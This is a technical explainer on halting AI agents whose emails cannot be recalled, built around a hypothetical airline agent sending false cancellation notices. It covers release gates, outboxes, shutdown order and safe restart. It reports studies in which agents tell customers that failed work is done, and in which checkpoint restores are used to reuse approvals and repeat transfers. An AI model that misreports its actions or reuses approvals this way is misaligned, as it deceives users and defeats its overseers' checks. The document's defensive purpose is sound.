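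A sealed transaction may still have to wait for other agents. Suppose one agent is moving a passenger to a new flight while a second agent, which read the booking a moment earlier, prepares an email saying the trip is cancelled. Atomix numbers pieces of work in order and holds the second agent's email until all earlier work on that booking has finished. If the first agent has changed the booking by then, the second agent's information is out of date, so Atomix discards the email and the second agent tries again with the updated booking.

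To apply this rule, Atomix keeps a marker called a frontier for each resource, such as a booking. A sealed transaction *T* may commit, meaning that its effects become final, only when

frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* in *R*(*T*).

Here *R*(*T*) is the set of resources that the transaction read or might change, and *e*(*T*) is the highest number on any of its recorded reads and effects. The software running the agents may move a frontier up to a number only when every lower-numbered transaction on that resource has committed or aborted. If the first agent's transaction is number 7 and the second agent's is number 8, the booking's frontier can't reach 8 until transaction 7 commits or aborts. Emails about other passengers' bookings don't have to wait.

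The rule depends on moving the frontiers correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately moved one too early, all 200 test transactions committed out of order, and when they never moved it, all 200 waited.

The rule also doesn't check whether an email is true. The airline's agent could complete each false notice without error or conflict, and Atomix would release it. Developers can add their own check just before the commit. In a test, Atomix committed all 22 invalid transactions without such a check and none with it. The airline's check could look up each flight's status, which would block the 5,400 false notices and release the 600 true ones, unless the mistake came from the status system itself.

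The number of emails a stop order blocks also depends on the size of the transaction. If each passenger's notice is its own transaction, the emails leave one by one, much as they do now. If the whole list is a single transaction, nothing leaves until the agent finishes at 600 seconds, so a stop that takes effect at 125 seconds blocks every email. But the 600 true notices would also wait for up to ten minutes, and one failure could delay or cancel them all. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend making each transaction one phase of an agent's work, which is larger than a single call but smaller than an entire long job.

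### Testing the hold on emails

Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether different methods could hold back emails that should not be sent. In each trial, an agent's task included reversible steps and an email, and the task was aborted for one of five reasons: a tool failed, the agent chose a different plan from several it was trying in parallel, its information went out of date, a final check rejected the result, or time ran out. They tested each method 100 times for each reason, or 500 times in all.

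| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 | When they went out |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 | Never |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 0 | Never |
| Locks and a log, with an email gate | 0 | Never |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 | Tool failures and timeouts |
| Atomix with the email tool misclassified | 300 | Rejected plans, outdated information and timeouts |
| Compensation alone | 400 | Every case except a failed final check |
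| No protection | 500 | Every case |

Compensation failed because it starts only after the email has been sent. Checkpoint replay reruns the work from a saved state, which can send the email again. In a companion test, every method delivered all 500 valid emails, so the three that leaked nothing did not do so by blocking every email.

The two other methods that matched Atomix needed extra work on the email tool. Try-confirm-cancel needs separate operations to prepare, confirm and cancel each tool's actions, which took about 50 lines of code per tool. The method with locks took about 30 lines and Atomix took 17. In a separate test where developers had set up try-confirm-cancel only for a database, every email from a rejected plan went out.

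Atomix needs 500 lines of shared code, though, compared with 115 for try-confirm-cancel and 168 for the method with locks. By those counts, Atomix takes less code overall than try-confirm-cancel once a company has 12 tools, and less than the method with locks once it has 26. An airline that only wants to hold one kind of email would write less code with either of the other methods. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote all the versions themselves, so the figures apply to the methods, not to commercial products.

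### Deciding which tools to hold

The 300 emails that leaked when Atomix had the wrong class for the email tool show how much depends on a label that a developer writes by hand. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a shared set of labels called Reversibility Classes, with a suggested policy for each:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act freely |
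| R1, restorable | The agent can put everything back exactly as it was | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without a person |

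An action is restorable only if the agent has a full record of the earlier state and the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Content delivered to an outsider fails the last condition, so it belongs in R4 even if the sender can delete the message afterwards, because deletion doesn't erase what people learned from it. A company can lower the class of some tools by arranging backups, but not that of a tool that discloses information to outsiders.

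The rules classify an action that also sends a notification by whether its main change is recoverable. If the airline's booking tool automatically emails passengers when it cancels a booking, that tool could therefore get a lower class than the email tool, even though passengers receive the same false news. The airline should hold the booking tool's emails too, or switch them off.

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, and put 115 in R4. Not all of those send messages, because R4 also includes tools that destroy data beyond recovery. The protocol's own labels, which mark whether a tool only reads data or can do damage, are a poor substitute for the classes. If the company had relied on those labels alone, 14 of the 98 R4 tools with comparable labels would have run without approval.

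The classes are still a draft, and the evidence that people would apply them consistently is weak. Sufi, a co-author, reviewed 150 tools and rated 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had suggested. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the original ones, including 30 of 34 for R4 but just 1 of 31 for R1. Sufi also moved 35 tools from lower classes into R4, so the original list may have missed some irreversible tools. One AI-assisted review can't establish which ratings are right, but it suggests that people will agree more easily that an email is irreversible than on what is safe to undo.

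### Why two sends can end half-done

Suppose the airline wants each passenger to get both an email and a text, or neither. It can hold both until the task succeeds, but it then has to release one before the other. If the mail provider accepts the email and the text provider then fails, the passenger gets only the email, which the airline can't take back.

To rule this out, both providers would have to promise to deliver their message and then wait for a final instruction. Databases can do this, but SMTP and most web services have no such step. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that no software on the sender's side can make up for its absence. When one send succeeds and a later one keeps failing, Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which effects went out and which did not. The airline can at least choose the order, and it should first send the message that would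 do less harm if the other never went out.

### Keeping held messages in an outbox

Held messages can wait in an outbox, a durable record of messages that a system is due to send but has not yet released. The airline's job queue also stores unsent emails, but it gives them to any free worker. An outbox holds each email until something marks it as ready.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe an outbox for agents. Each entry records the destination, the content, the earlier results that the content came from, whether the agent has the authority to send it, an idempotency key and a status. The status can be:

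- pending, while the message waits for checks or approval;
- released, once Cordon has sent it on;
- aborted, if a check fails or someone refuses it;
- manually recovered, presumably once a person has worked out what happened to it.

If the airline held its emails in such an outbox, the operator could mark every pending entry from the agent's run as aborted. When Cordon restarts after a crash, it keeps aborted entries aborted and continues to hold pending ones. It resends a released message only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

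Recording where a message's content came from makes it possible to run checks that can't be done on the message alone. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an agent investigating a fault reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to a company chat channel. Each step looks reasonable, but the record connects the message to the key, so Cordon can hold the message.

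Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks that each led to a harmful action. With no protection, the agent carried out all 45 actions. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped them all. The researchers built the tasks around the kinds of harm that Cordon tracks, such as leaked secrets and mass deletions, so a high score was likely. None of the tasks involved a false statement like the airline's, which Cordon might well have released.

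### Holding every message for a fixed time

The simplest hold is a fixed delay, which requires no information about the agent's task. Leggett (2009), in *New in Labs*, introduced Gmail's "Undo Send" as a five-second delay. Clicking "Undo" during the delay stops the email, but Gmail can't recall it afterward. Users can now choose a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, according to Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*.

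Gmail still sends the email if the browser closes or crashes during the delay. That suits people who have finished writing, but it would be dangerous for an agent, because its held emails would still go out after its program was ended. The operator has to be able to delete them, so the airline should hold them in its own system rather than schedule them with a provider, which may refuse a late cancellation.

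The right delay depends on how quickly someone notices a mistake. Suppose this takes *m* seconds on average, and that the chance of noticing in the next second is always the same, however much time has passed. The detection time then follows an exponential distribution, and a hold of *h* seconds catches a wrong message with probability

*P* = 1 − e^(−*h*/*m*).

For an average of 120 seconds, the time that the airline's operator took, the results are:

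| Hold | Wrong messages caught |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 4% |
| 30 seconds | 22% |
| 120 seconds | 63% |
| 300 seconds | 92% |
| 600 seconds | 99% |

Gmail's longest delay would therefore miss more than three-quarters of the mistakes. People who write their own email often spot an error as soon as they press "Send", but an operator supervising an agent may not have read the message.

Only the ratio of *h* to *m* matters, so halving the time it takes to notice a mistake catches as many mistakes as doubling the hold, without delaying email any longer. The time a stop order takes to work must be subtracted from the hold. With the airline's five-second delay, a 30-second hold leaves only 25 seconds to notice a mistake and catches 19% of mistakes instead of 22%, while a five-second hold would catch none.

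The formula applies to a single wrong message, or the first in a series. Later ones are easier to catch because the operator has had time to notice the earlier ones. If an agent writes another wrong email 60 seconds after its first, a 30-second hold gives the operator 90 seconds from the first email to stop the later one, and the chance of catching it rises to 53%.

In the airline's case, a 30-second hold would have delayed sending by 30 seconds, so the provider would have accepted 684 emails instead of 900 by the time the stop took effect at 125 seconds. With a 300-second hold, the provider would have accepted none, and the operator could have deleted all 1,250.

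The calculation also assumes that someone can notice the mistake before any recipient does. If the airline learns of errors only when passengers complain, a hold only delays the complaints. The airline needs a person or program to check the held emails, for example by comparing the number of cancellation notices with the number of passengers on cancelled flights. Detection may also be much slower at night, when nobody is watching, so a calculation based on the daytime average would overestimate the hold's benefit.

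### Late messages and outdated approvals

A 300-second hold delays every correct message by five minutes. Passengers whose flights leave tomorrow will hardly notice, but notice of a gate change ten minutes before boarding might arrive too late, and a login code might expire. The airline could use a short hold for urgent messages and a long one for the rest. The agent should not choose which hold applies, because a mistaken agent could mark its false notices as urgent.

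A hold that lasts until a task finishes has no fixed length. If an agent freezes, Atomix may hold its emails, and those of other agents working on the same booking, until the software running the agents stops waiting for the frozen agent.

An email can also become wrong while it waits. The airline might reinstate a flight after an employee has approved the cancellation notice but before the notice goes out. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 published security warnings, covering three agent products, about approvals that failed to protect the user. In five of them, the approval remained valid after the facts behind it had changed, and in the other 12 it didn't cover what the agent did. The airline should therefore check the flight's status again when it releases the email, and make sure the text is the one the employee approved.

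### Approval fatigue

If an employee took ten seconds to approve each of the airline's 6,000 notices, approving them all would take almost 17 hours. Even an agent that has to ask only before actions that are hard to undo can make many requests. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to records of 200 simulated airline conversations and counted 332 points where the agent would have had to ask.

People who get many permission requests may stop reading them. Only three of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) said they read the requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them go away. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who had to approve an agent's actions accepted 96 (40%) of the 238 requests that went beyond its task.

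Reviewers may also check less carefully as they gain experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 28% to 42%, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the change. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they can't prove it.

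The airline could ask for approval less often and include more information in each request. A single request to send 6,000 cancellation notices, shown next to a count of 600 affected passengers, would make the mistake easier to notice than 6,000 separate requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that permission requests should show whether the user could recover from the action, with stronger warnings for irreversible ones. The stronger warnings would work only if they stayed rare.

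### Agents that report a held email as sent

When Atomix holds an email, it reports the email to the agent as queued, and the agent continues with its task. The agent may then tell a passenger in a chat that the email has been sent. If the operator deletes the held email a minute later, the passenger will be expecting a message that won't arrive.

Agents often report failed or unfinished actions as complete. *HINTBench* (2026), a test of agent behaviour, has a category for this error, which includes saying that an order has gone through when it is still a draft. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a broader category covering false accounts of what an agent did makes up 10.3% of the user reports collected. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 1,797 simulated airline conversations. The agents failed in 393 of them, and in 45% of those failures they told the customer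 that the work was done.

Some newer models seem to err in the other direction. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) asked agents which stage a customer-service task had reached. GPT-6 Astra was right every time while work was under way, once the researchers removed formatting that hid its answers. After the task was complete, it was right only 48% of the time, and its wrong answers all named an earlier stage. An agent like this might say an email is still waiting when it has already been sent. Neither Advani nor Wang and colleagues tested held emails, so an airline would have to test how its own agent describes them.

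An agent may resend an email if it doesn't believe the first one has gone. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested agents on simulated services, including email, that sometimes completed a request after reporting a timeout. When the request took effect 90 seconds late, the leading models often looked for it, found nothing and tried again, creating a duplicate in 56% of trials. An agent that searches the "Sent" folder for a held email will also find nothing, although a clear "queued" reply should make it less likely to try again than a timeout would.

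The airline's outbox should also check idempotency keys, because duplicates fell from 28% to 4% across all the faults tested when every service accepted them. The tool's reply should include a notice that the email has not been sent and that someone may still cancel it. The airline should use the outbox's records to tell passengers or operators whether an email went out, because the agent can confirm only that it requested the email.

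## Shutdown order, the record of what was sent, and restart

A release gate can block the airline's remaining emails, but the operator still has to shut down everything else that might send messages, find out which passengers got an email, and decide when the agent may run again. Several long-standing design rules for stopping and restarting industrial machines also apply to agents.

### Three ways to stop

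IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop, which Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls, defines as follows:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the machine's moving parts immediately.
- Category 1 uses the power to bring the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

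ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the standard for emergency stops, allows them to use only stop category 0 or 1. Which one is safer depends on the machine. For example, ISO notes that a magnetic chuck, which holds a piece of metal in place while a machine works on it, may have to keep running after the stop.

A category 2 stop suits routine interruptions. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes robots that stop when a worker enters their area and may restart automatically once sensors show it is clear. Someone who has pressed an emergency stop needs to know that the machine won't restart by itself.

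For an agent that sends messages, the equivalents are cutting it off at once, letting it finish a safe unit of work, and pausing it. Most of the airline's cancellation emails are false, so its agent should be cut off at once, with the gate blocking every email from the moment the stop takes effect.

It is better to finish a unit of work when stopping halfway would mislead someone. Suppose the agent is correctly rebooking passengers. It first emails each passenger that the morning flight is cancelled and to stay at home for now, then sends a second email with the new flight, which leaves at 2:20 that afternoon. If an operator halts the agent between the two emails because it is overloading the booking system, the passenger stays at home and misses the new flight. The gate should release the second email to anyone who has had the first, for perhaps 30 seconds, and then close. This works only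 if the emails are true. A safer design would put both facts in one email, so that a stop could not separate them.

Pausing makes sense for a short outage, such as when the airline's flight-status system goes down for ten minutes. The agent keeps its credentials and its place in the list, and continues when the system returns. But a pause is a poor emergency stop, because a bug or an automatic rule could restart the agent while it still has everything it needs to send email.

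ISO requires that a single human action start an emergency stop, and that the person deciding to use it should not have to consider the consequences. The airline's designers should therefore have settled beforehand what will happen to the 600 true notices, so that the operator does not have to work it out at 120 seconds. The stop must then hold until someone resets it by hand, no start command may work in the meantime, and the reset must not start the machine. If a site has several stop buttons, ISO also requires a clear indication of which machinery each one controls. A button marked "Stop everything" that left the airline's workers running would not meet that requirement.

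The EU's AI Act has a requirement of this kind for high-risk AI systems, which include some used in hiring. The people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that "allows the system to come to a halt in a safe state", according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The EU postponed this requirement, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. It will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and to those built into products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association.

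An agent that only tells passengers about cancellations probably isn't high-risk under the Act. The article also doesn't define a safe state, so companies have to define it for their own systems. An agent that has halted while its workers still email passengers would be hard to call safe.

### The order of shutdown

ISO notes that stopping a machine appropriately may require a predetermined sequence. For the airline, a sensible sequence would be:

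1. Close the gate to run 41, the agent's run. This takes one command and blocks every later email that goes through the gate, so the operator can carry out the other steps without racing the workers.

2. Freeze the queue so that workers can't take more messages, but don't delete anything. Without the freeze, workers would keep picking up emails that the gate refuses, and the queue would keep offering them again. The 340 waiting emails are evidence of what the agent wrote, and some of them may be true. An airline without a gate may have to delete them to stop them, in which case it should copy them first.

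3. Cancel whatever the mail provider is still holding. The airline has to log in to do this, so it comes before revoking credentials. If the agent has scheduled emails for the next few minutes, a second person should start on this step immediately, because the provider may refuse a late cancellation.

4. Revoke the credentials that the agent and workers use. This blocks programs that bypass the gate, and it prevents an agent with access to the provider account from undoing the cancellations. Revocation can take minutes to work, which is why it shouldn't be the first step. The operator should keep a separate read-only login for checking what the provider accepted.

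5. Stop the workers and any other agents that the first one started. The workers can no longer get permission to send, so the operator can give them a minute to record the provider's last replies. Killing them earlier would have left more emails marked "outcome unknown". But if another agent is texting passengers by a route that the gate doesn't cover, the operator should stop that agent first.

6. Copy the logs of the agent, queue, gate, workers and provider before anyone repairs or restarts anything. By this point the logs include the workers' final entries.

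The operator also has to withdraw any open approval requests. Joshi warns that if one stays on an employee's screen, clicking "Allow" after the stop can still trigger the action.

Correction notices must still be able to go out throughout the shutdown. ISO says that an emergency stop must not interfere with other protective functions, such as releasing trapped people or putting out fires. Telling passengers that their flights are running is a protective function too. If the operator pauses the airline's whole account with the mail provider, the corrections can't go out either. The corrections need their own credentials, which the agent can't use, and a named employee who can approve them.

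This order is based on how the parts depend on one another, not on experiments comparing it with alternatives. However, a damaging past incident supports closing the outlet before repairing anything.

Knight Capital, a US trading firm, made a software fault worse on 1 August 2012 by trying to fix it while orders were still going out. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in a 2013 order. Knight had installed new trading code on seven of its eight servers but missed the last one. When the market opened, old code on that server began sending orders without registering that it had already filled them. Staff then removed the new code from the other seven servers, and customers' orders set off the old code on those servers as well.

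Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost over $460 million. The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate controls just before orders reached the market, and had no procedures to guide staff through such an incident. With such a control, the engineers could have blocked the orders before looking for the fault. The airline's engineers might likewise want to restore last week's version of the agent, but they should wait until the gate is closed and the logs are safe.

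### Recording each send

Once sending has stopped, the airline needs to know what happened to each of the 1,250 emails the agent composed. It can find out only if, for each email, the workers recorded that they were about to send it before contacting the provider, and then recorded the provider's reply.

The worker records its intention to send an email before contacting the provider, and records the result after the provider replies. A crash between the two leaves an intention without a result, so the operator knows which emails to check. If the worker recorded only replies, a crash just after the provider accepted an email would make that email look unsent. If it recorded the email as sent before contacting the provider, a crash before the email went out would leave a false entry.

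Joshi applies the same rule to every tool call with side effects. The program can hand each entry to the operating system, which protects the entry if the program stops abruptly. It can also force the entry onto the disk, which takes longer but protects it from a power cut. Joshi's program does only the first.

In the airline's system, the gate saves each permission before the worker acts on it, so that entry can serve as the record of intention. At 125 seconds, the emails fall into these groups:

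| What the record contains | Status | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No permission to send | Not sent | 340 |
| Permission, and the provider's acceptance | Sent | 900 |
| Permission, but no reply from the provider | Outcome unknown | 10 |

An email the provider refused would also count as not sent. An email is "sent" once it has passed its release point, even if it hasn't reached the passenger's inbox. The first group is also reliable only if every email has to go through the gate.

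After a crash, Joshi's program marks each unfinished call "outcome unknown, check before repeating", even if the call never started. That mistake is safe but creates extra work. If the airline's system did the same with the queued emails, the operator would have to investigate 350 emails instead of 10.

### Settling the unknown sends

An email may have been sent even if no reply came back. A check that finds no sent email can also be out of date a minute later, because the request may still be on its way.

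*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) describes a reimbursement email that a user has approved. The provider sends it, but its reply is lost. Even a program that doesn't simply retry can cause a duplicate. If it declares the first attempt failed and gets permission to send a replacement, both the delayed original and the replacement could arrive.

AID-Guard, a system built to prevent this, keeps the original approval reserved until the outcome of the request is established. It first looks up the request in the provider's records. If the provider has completed the request, AID-Guard records the result. If AID-Guard has accepted evidence that nothing happened, it blocks the original request from taking effect later. Only then may it free the approval or allow one replacement. If the provider can't support this procedure, the outcome stays unknown and AID-Guard doesn't retry automatically.

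Tong and colleagues tested the procedure with two online services. They ran 40 trials that closed off one request before issuing its replacement, 30 in which a payment's confirmation and cancellation overlapped, and 10 recoveries from a crash. None produced a duplicate. But AID-Guard's strictest form, which accepts only actions that exactly match an approved list, reduced agents' success on legitimate work by 35 to 44 percentage points. The drop might be smaller for an airline whose notices all follow one template.

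Suppose the airline's provider lets customers look up emails by idempotency key. The operator waits until the revoked credentials have stopped working, so that the provider can't accept a delayed request after the check. If the provider's log lags behind its sending, the operator also waits for the log to catch up. The operator then uses the read-only login to look up the 10 keys. The provider has accepted six of the emails and has no record of the other four.

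The final count is therefore 906 sent and 344 held. If the airline had assumed that all 10 sends had failed, it would have left six passengers off its list of people who got an email, while assuming that all 10 had succeeded might have led it to send corrections to four people who never received the original. An airline whose provider offers no lookup would have to keep treating all 10 as possibly delivered.

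### Restarting without repeating the mistake

The airline should treat resetting the stop and starting the agent as separate decisions, as ISO does for machines. Run 41 is cancelled permanently, and the corrected job becomes run 42.

Going back to an earlier saved state often won't remove the mistake. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using an AI model to trace each failure to its origin. The errors began early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. Restoring the agent's state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy, so the restored agent would have repeated it. These were mostly research tasks, and people checked the model's tracing only indirectly, through comparisons with existing human labels. Likewise, if the airline's passenger list was wrong from the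 start, an agent restored to its state at 60 seconds would send the false notices again.

#### Checking the held emails

The 344 held emails should not go out just because the gate has reopened. Most may be false, and even those that were true when written may now be out of date. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) lists four things that can change between an agent's decision and its action: the data it read, the outside evidence it consulted, the policies that apply, and its authority to act.

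He and Yu propose two tests. The strict one allows an action only if nothing the agent relied on has changed. The weaker one allows it if it is acceptable under the current facts and policies. Suppose a passenger's flight is cancelled, but the passenger changed seats after the agent read the booking. The strict test would reject the cancellation notice, while the weaker one could release it because the seat no longer matters. The weaker test suits the airline better, provided someone has listed the right conditions. In experiments with 28 sequences of events, their prototype prevented every error they introduced and added an average of 3.22 milliseconds to each action.

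The airline should make this check against a different source from the one that misled the agent. It also has to consider the 4,750 passengers whose emails the agent never wrote, because some of their flights may really be cancelled. SoundGate detects duplicates only within one run, so the airline has to give run 42 the list of 906 sent emails to avoid writing again to passengers who have already had a true notice.

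The agent's own history is a poor source for any of this. It contains 1,250 reports of success, one for each email that entered the queue. Programs can also give the model a false account of the stop. Joshi describes cases in which a stop caused the program to withdraw an approval request, but the program told the model that a person had refused the request and not to retry. An agent acting on this might leave out a passenger who needs a notice.

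#### Old approvals and deliberate stops

An employee who approved the list for run 41 approved the mistake in it, so run 42 needs a new approval. Reusing an old approval can also make an action happen more than once. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, had several processes resume the same paused run at once, which could happen if an operator restarted an agent by hand while recovery software was also restarting it. In 36 of 40 test conditions, every process carried out the action that a person had approved once. With two processes on separate machines, the action happened twice in all ten trials. Khan's repair records in shared storage that the approval has been used, so one process continues and the others stop before acting.

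Recovery software can also undo the stop. Some programs leave a marker while they are working so that, if they crash, they resume when restarted. Joshi warns that this marker can survive a deliberate stop. Suppose the airline's operator kills the agent, and the computer restarts overnight to install an update. The agent finds the marker, treats the stop as a crash and continues through the passenger list from where it left off. To prevent this, the stop command should save "stopped by operator" before ending the program, and the recovery software should check for that entry first.

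Even with these precautions, the first emails from run 42 should go out slowly. Run 41 sent 7.2 messages a second, so the provider had accepted 900 when the stop took effect after 125 seconds. At six messages a minute, it would have accepted only 12. Once an employee has checked the first few notices against the flight schedule, the airline can raise the rate.

### Why restored agents send again

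Many frameworks save checkpoints, which are copies of an agent's state, and can restore one after a failure. Restoring a checkpoint doesn't restore the outside world. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, identify five ways in which this causes trouble, even when nobody has tampered with the checkpoint. In the airline's case, they could look like this:

- The checkpoint leaves out part of the system. The agent goes back to its state at 60 seconds, but the job queue still holds the emails it wrote later.
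- Parts of the restored system come from different times. The agent has the old passenger list, together with a later note that an employee has checked the list.
- Something outside has changed, such as a flight that the airline has reinstated.
- The model makes a different choice the second time, and words a notice differently.
- The checkpoint has no record of emails that went out after the agent saved it.

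Wu and colleagues used such failures to attack three real agent systems. The results included unauthorised mail forwarding and a duplicate payment.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how an agent restored from a checkpoint could get past a check for duplicates. The agent, which ran on the model Qwen3-32B, transferred money through a simulated bank that recognised repeated requests by their reference number. A failure then returned the agent to a checkpoint saved before the transfer. The agent made the transfer again with a new reference number, so the bank accepted it. This duplicate transfer occurred in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 trials without one.

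The same thing can happen with permissions. In another of their scenarios, a manager approves deleting one customer's data, and the agent uses the approval. A malicious employee then rewinds the agent to the moment before the deletion and tells it to delete someone else's data. The agent still holds the approval and has no memory of using it. Both attempts to reuse an approval succeeded when the server checked only that it was genuine, but the server rejected every attempt when it also kept a list of used approvals.

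ACRFence, the defence that Zheng and colleagues propose, keeps a log of irreversible actions outside the agent. After a restore, a language model compares each new request with the log. If the request means the same as an earlier one, ACRFence returns the earlier reply without acting again. If the request differs in a way that matters, such as having a different recipient, ACRFence blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work. ACRFence also warns the agent if it is about to reuse an approval that has already been used.

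This could prevent the airline's restored agent from sending a reworded notice to any of the 906 passengers who already have one. It might not stop the 344 held emails, because those never went out, so the log would have no earlier send to compare them with. The airline would still need the fence around run 41. Zheng and colleagues have not yet built or tested ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the model making the comparison could make errors or be manipulated by an attacker.

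### Stop drills

An airline can find many of these failures before an emergency by stopping a test copy of its system at different moments. The copy should use made-up passengers and a dummy mail provider that logs everything it receives. Joshi's test for stopping uses a scripted model, which can hold a reply open so that the tester can stop the program at exactly the chosen point. For the airline, the drills could include these:

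| Moment of the stop | What should happen | Failure to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The model is writing a reply | No tool starts and no new model request goes out | The program carries out calls from a half-finished reply |
| An approval request is open | The request disappears | A late "Allow" sends the email |
| Emails are waiting in the queue | They stay there | Workers keep sending them |
| A worker has permission but hasn't sent | At most one more email goes out per worker | The worker sends several |
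| A worker is waiting for the provider's reply | The record marks the email "outcome unknown" | The system marks it as failed and sends it again |
| A program is waiting to retry | It makes no further attempt | The retry goes ahead |
| The operator has reset the stop | Nothing goes out until someone starts a new run | The old run resumes by itself |

The airline should also kill the programs partway through a send, restart them, and check that the record lists each email in the right group. While the system is stopped, an employee should send a test correction to check that the stop doesn't block corrections too.

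The drills in the table need more than one pass, because some failures depend on timing. One of Joshi's stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and nobody found the cause. Joshi recommends running the drills most prone to timing failures thirty times. A fault that occurs in one run out of ten has a 35% chance of not appearing in ten runs, but only a 4% chance of not appearing in thirty.

Testers should count escaped emails at the dummy provider, because the agent's own reports may be wrong. Joshi advises counting requests by sequence number, since two events in the same millisecond can have identical timestamps. The count also has to continue for longer than the queue might hide a message. A tester who stopped counting after ten seconds would miss an email that SQS offers to another worker after thirty.

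The airline can then compare the count with its forecast of at most 46 emails after the stop order. If the dummy provider receives 60, either at least 14 came by a route that the stop doesn't cover, or the stop took longer than five seconds.

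## What compensation can and cannot restore

The airline can now account for every email its agent composed, but 906 of them are past their release point. It can't take back the false ones, so it has to compensate for them with new actions. Much of the theory of compensation comes from database research of the 1980s. Those databases recorded accounts and seat reservations, where a reversing entry often fully corrects an error. A message is harder to reverse because someone may have read it.

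### Actions that nobody can undo

In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) sorts a program's actions by whether they must be undone, and can be, if the program abandons its work. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no undoing. Protected actions, such as changing a database record, must be undone and can be. Real actions, such as paying out cash or moving parts of an aeroplane's wings, can't be undone. Gray counted ordinary messages as protected, presumably because they passed between programs in a system that could withhold or reverse them. An email to a passenger is a real action because it can't be undone once it has been sent.

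Gray's rule is to defer real actions until the whole job is certain to go ahead, which is also how an outbox works. Once a real action has happened, the only remedy is a compensating transaction. For example, an employer who has underpaid someone pays the difference, and a bookkeeper who finds a mistake adds a correcting entry without erasing the original.

In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, Gray gave the example of handing someone a dollar bill. The only way to reverse this is to ask for it back, and the other person may refuse. A bookkeeper can correct an entry without anyone's cooperation, but a correction notice works only if the passenger opens it, believes it and acts on it.

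### Sagas

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a general method for compensating long jobs, which they called a saga. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply it to AI agents. A saga divides a job into steps, *T1* to *Tn*, each of which either finishes or has no effect. Each step has a compensation, *C1*, *C2* and so on. A saga may end in only two ways. Either every step succeeds,

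*T1*, *T2*, …, *Tn*

or a step fails after the first *k* have succeeded, and the system compensates for those *k* steps in reverse order:

*T1*, …, *Tk*, *Ck*, …, *C1*.

At least one step has failed in the second case, so *k* is at most *n* − 1 and the last step never needs a compensation.

Suppose an agent books a trip in four steps, and the card payment fails after the other three have succeeded:

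| Step | Compensation | What may remain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| *T1*: reserve a seat | *C1*: release the seat | Other customers found the flight full and went elsewhere |
| *T2*: reserve a hotel room | *C2*: cancel the room | A cancellation fee |
| *T3*: email a confirmation | *C3*: email the customer that the booking failed | The first email, and whatever the customer did after reading it |
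| *T4*: charge the card | None | Nothing |

The second email has to identify the confirmation it replaces, tell the customer that they have no seat or room, and explain how to book again. Because a saga undoes steps in reverse order, it would send this email first, before the agent has tried to cancel the hotel. If the email promised that the customer owes nothing and the hotel then charged a fee, the agent would have to send another correction. The agent should either send the email last or include only what is already settled.

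Moving the confirmation to the end of the saga avoids this problem because no later step can fail, but two others remain. One is that a saga assumes a failed step had no effect, which may be untrue of an email marked "outcome unknown". If the provider accepts the confirmation but its reply never arrives, the saga treats *T3* as failed and cancels the hotel and the seat without telling the customer.

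The other problem is that a saga compensates only when a step fails. None of the airline's steps failed, because the provider accepted the false notices along with the true ones. An operator who discovers a mistake after the job has succeeded needs a compensation for every step, including the last, and a way to start those compensations by hand.

### Rolling back a program but not its audience

Instead of compensating, an operator might try to return the whole system to an earlier state. This is difficult even when only programs are involved. If the sender of a message is rolled back to a point before it sent the message, the receiver has to be rolled back too, or it will have received a message that no program sent. Each rollback can force another until the whole system has returned to its initial state.

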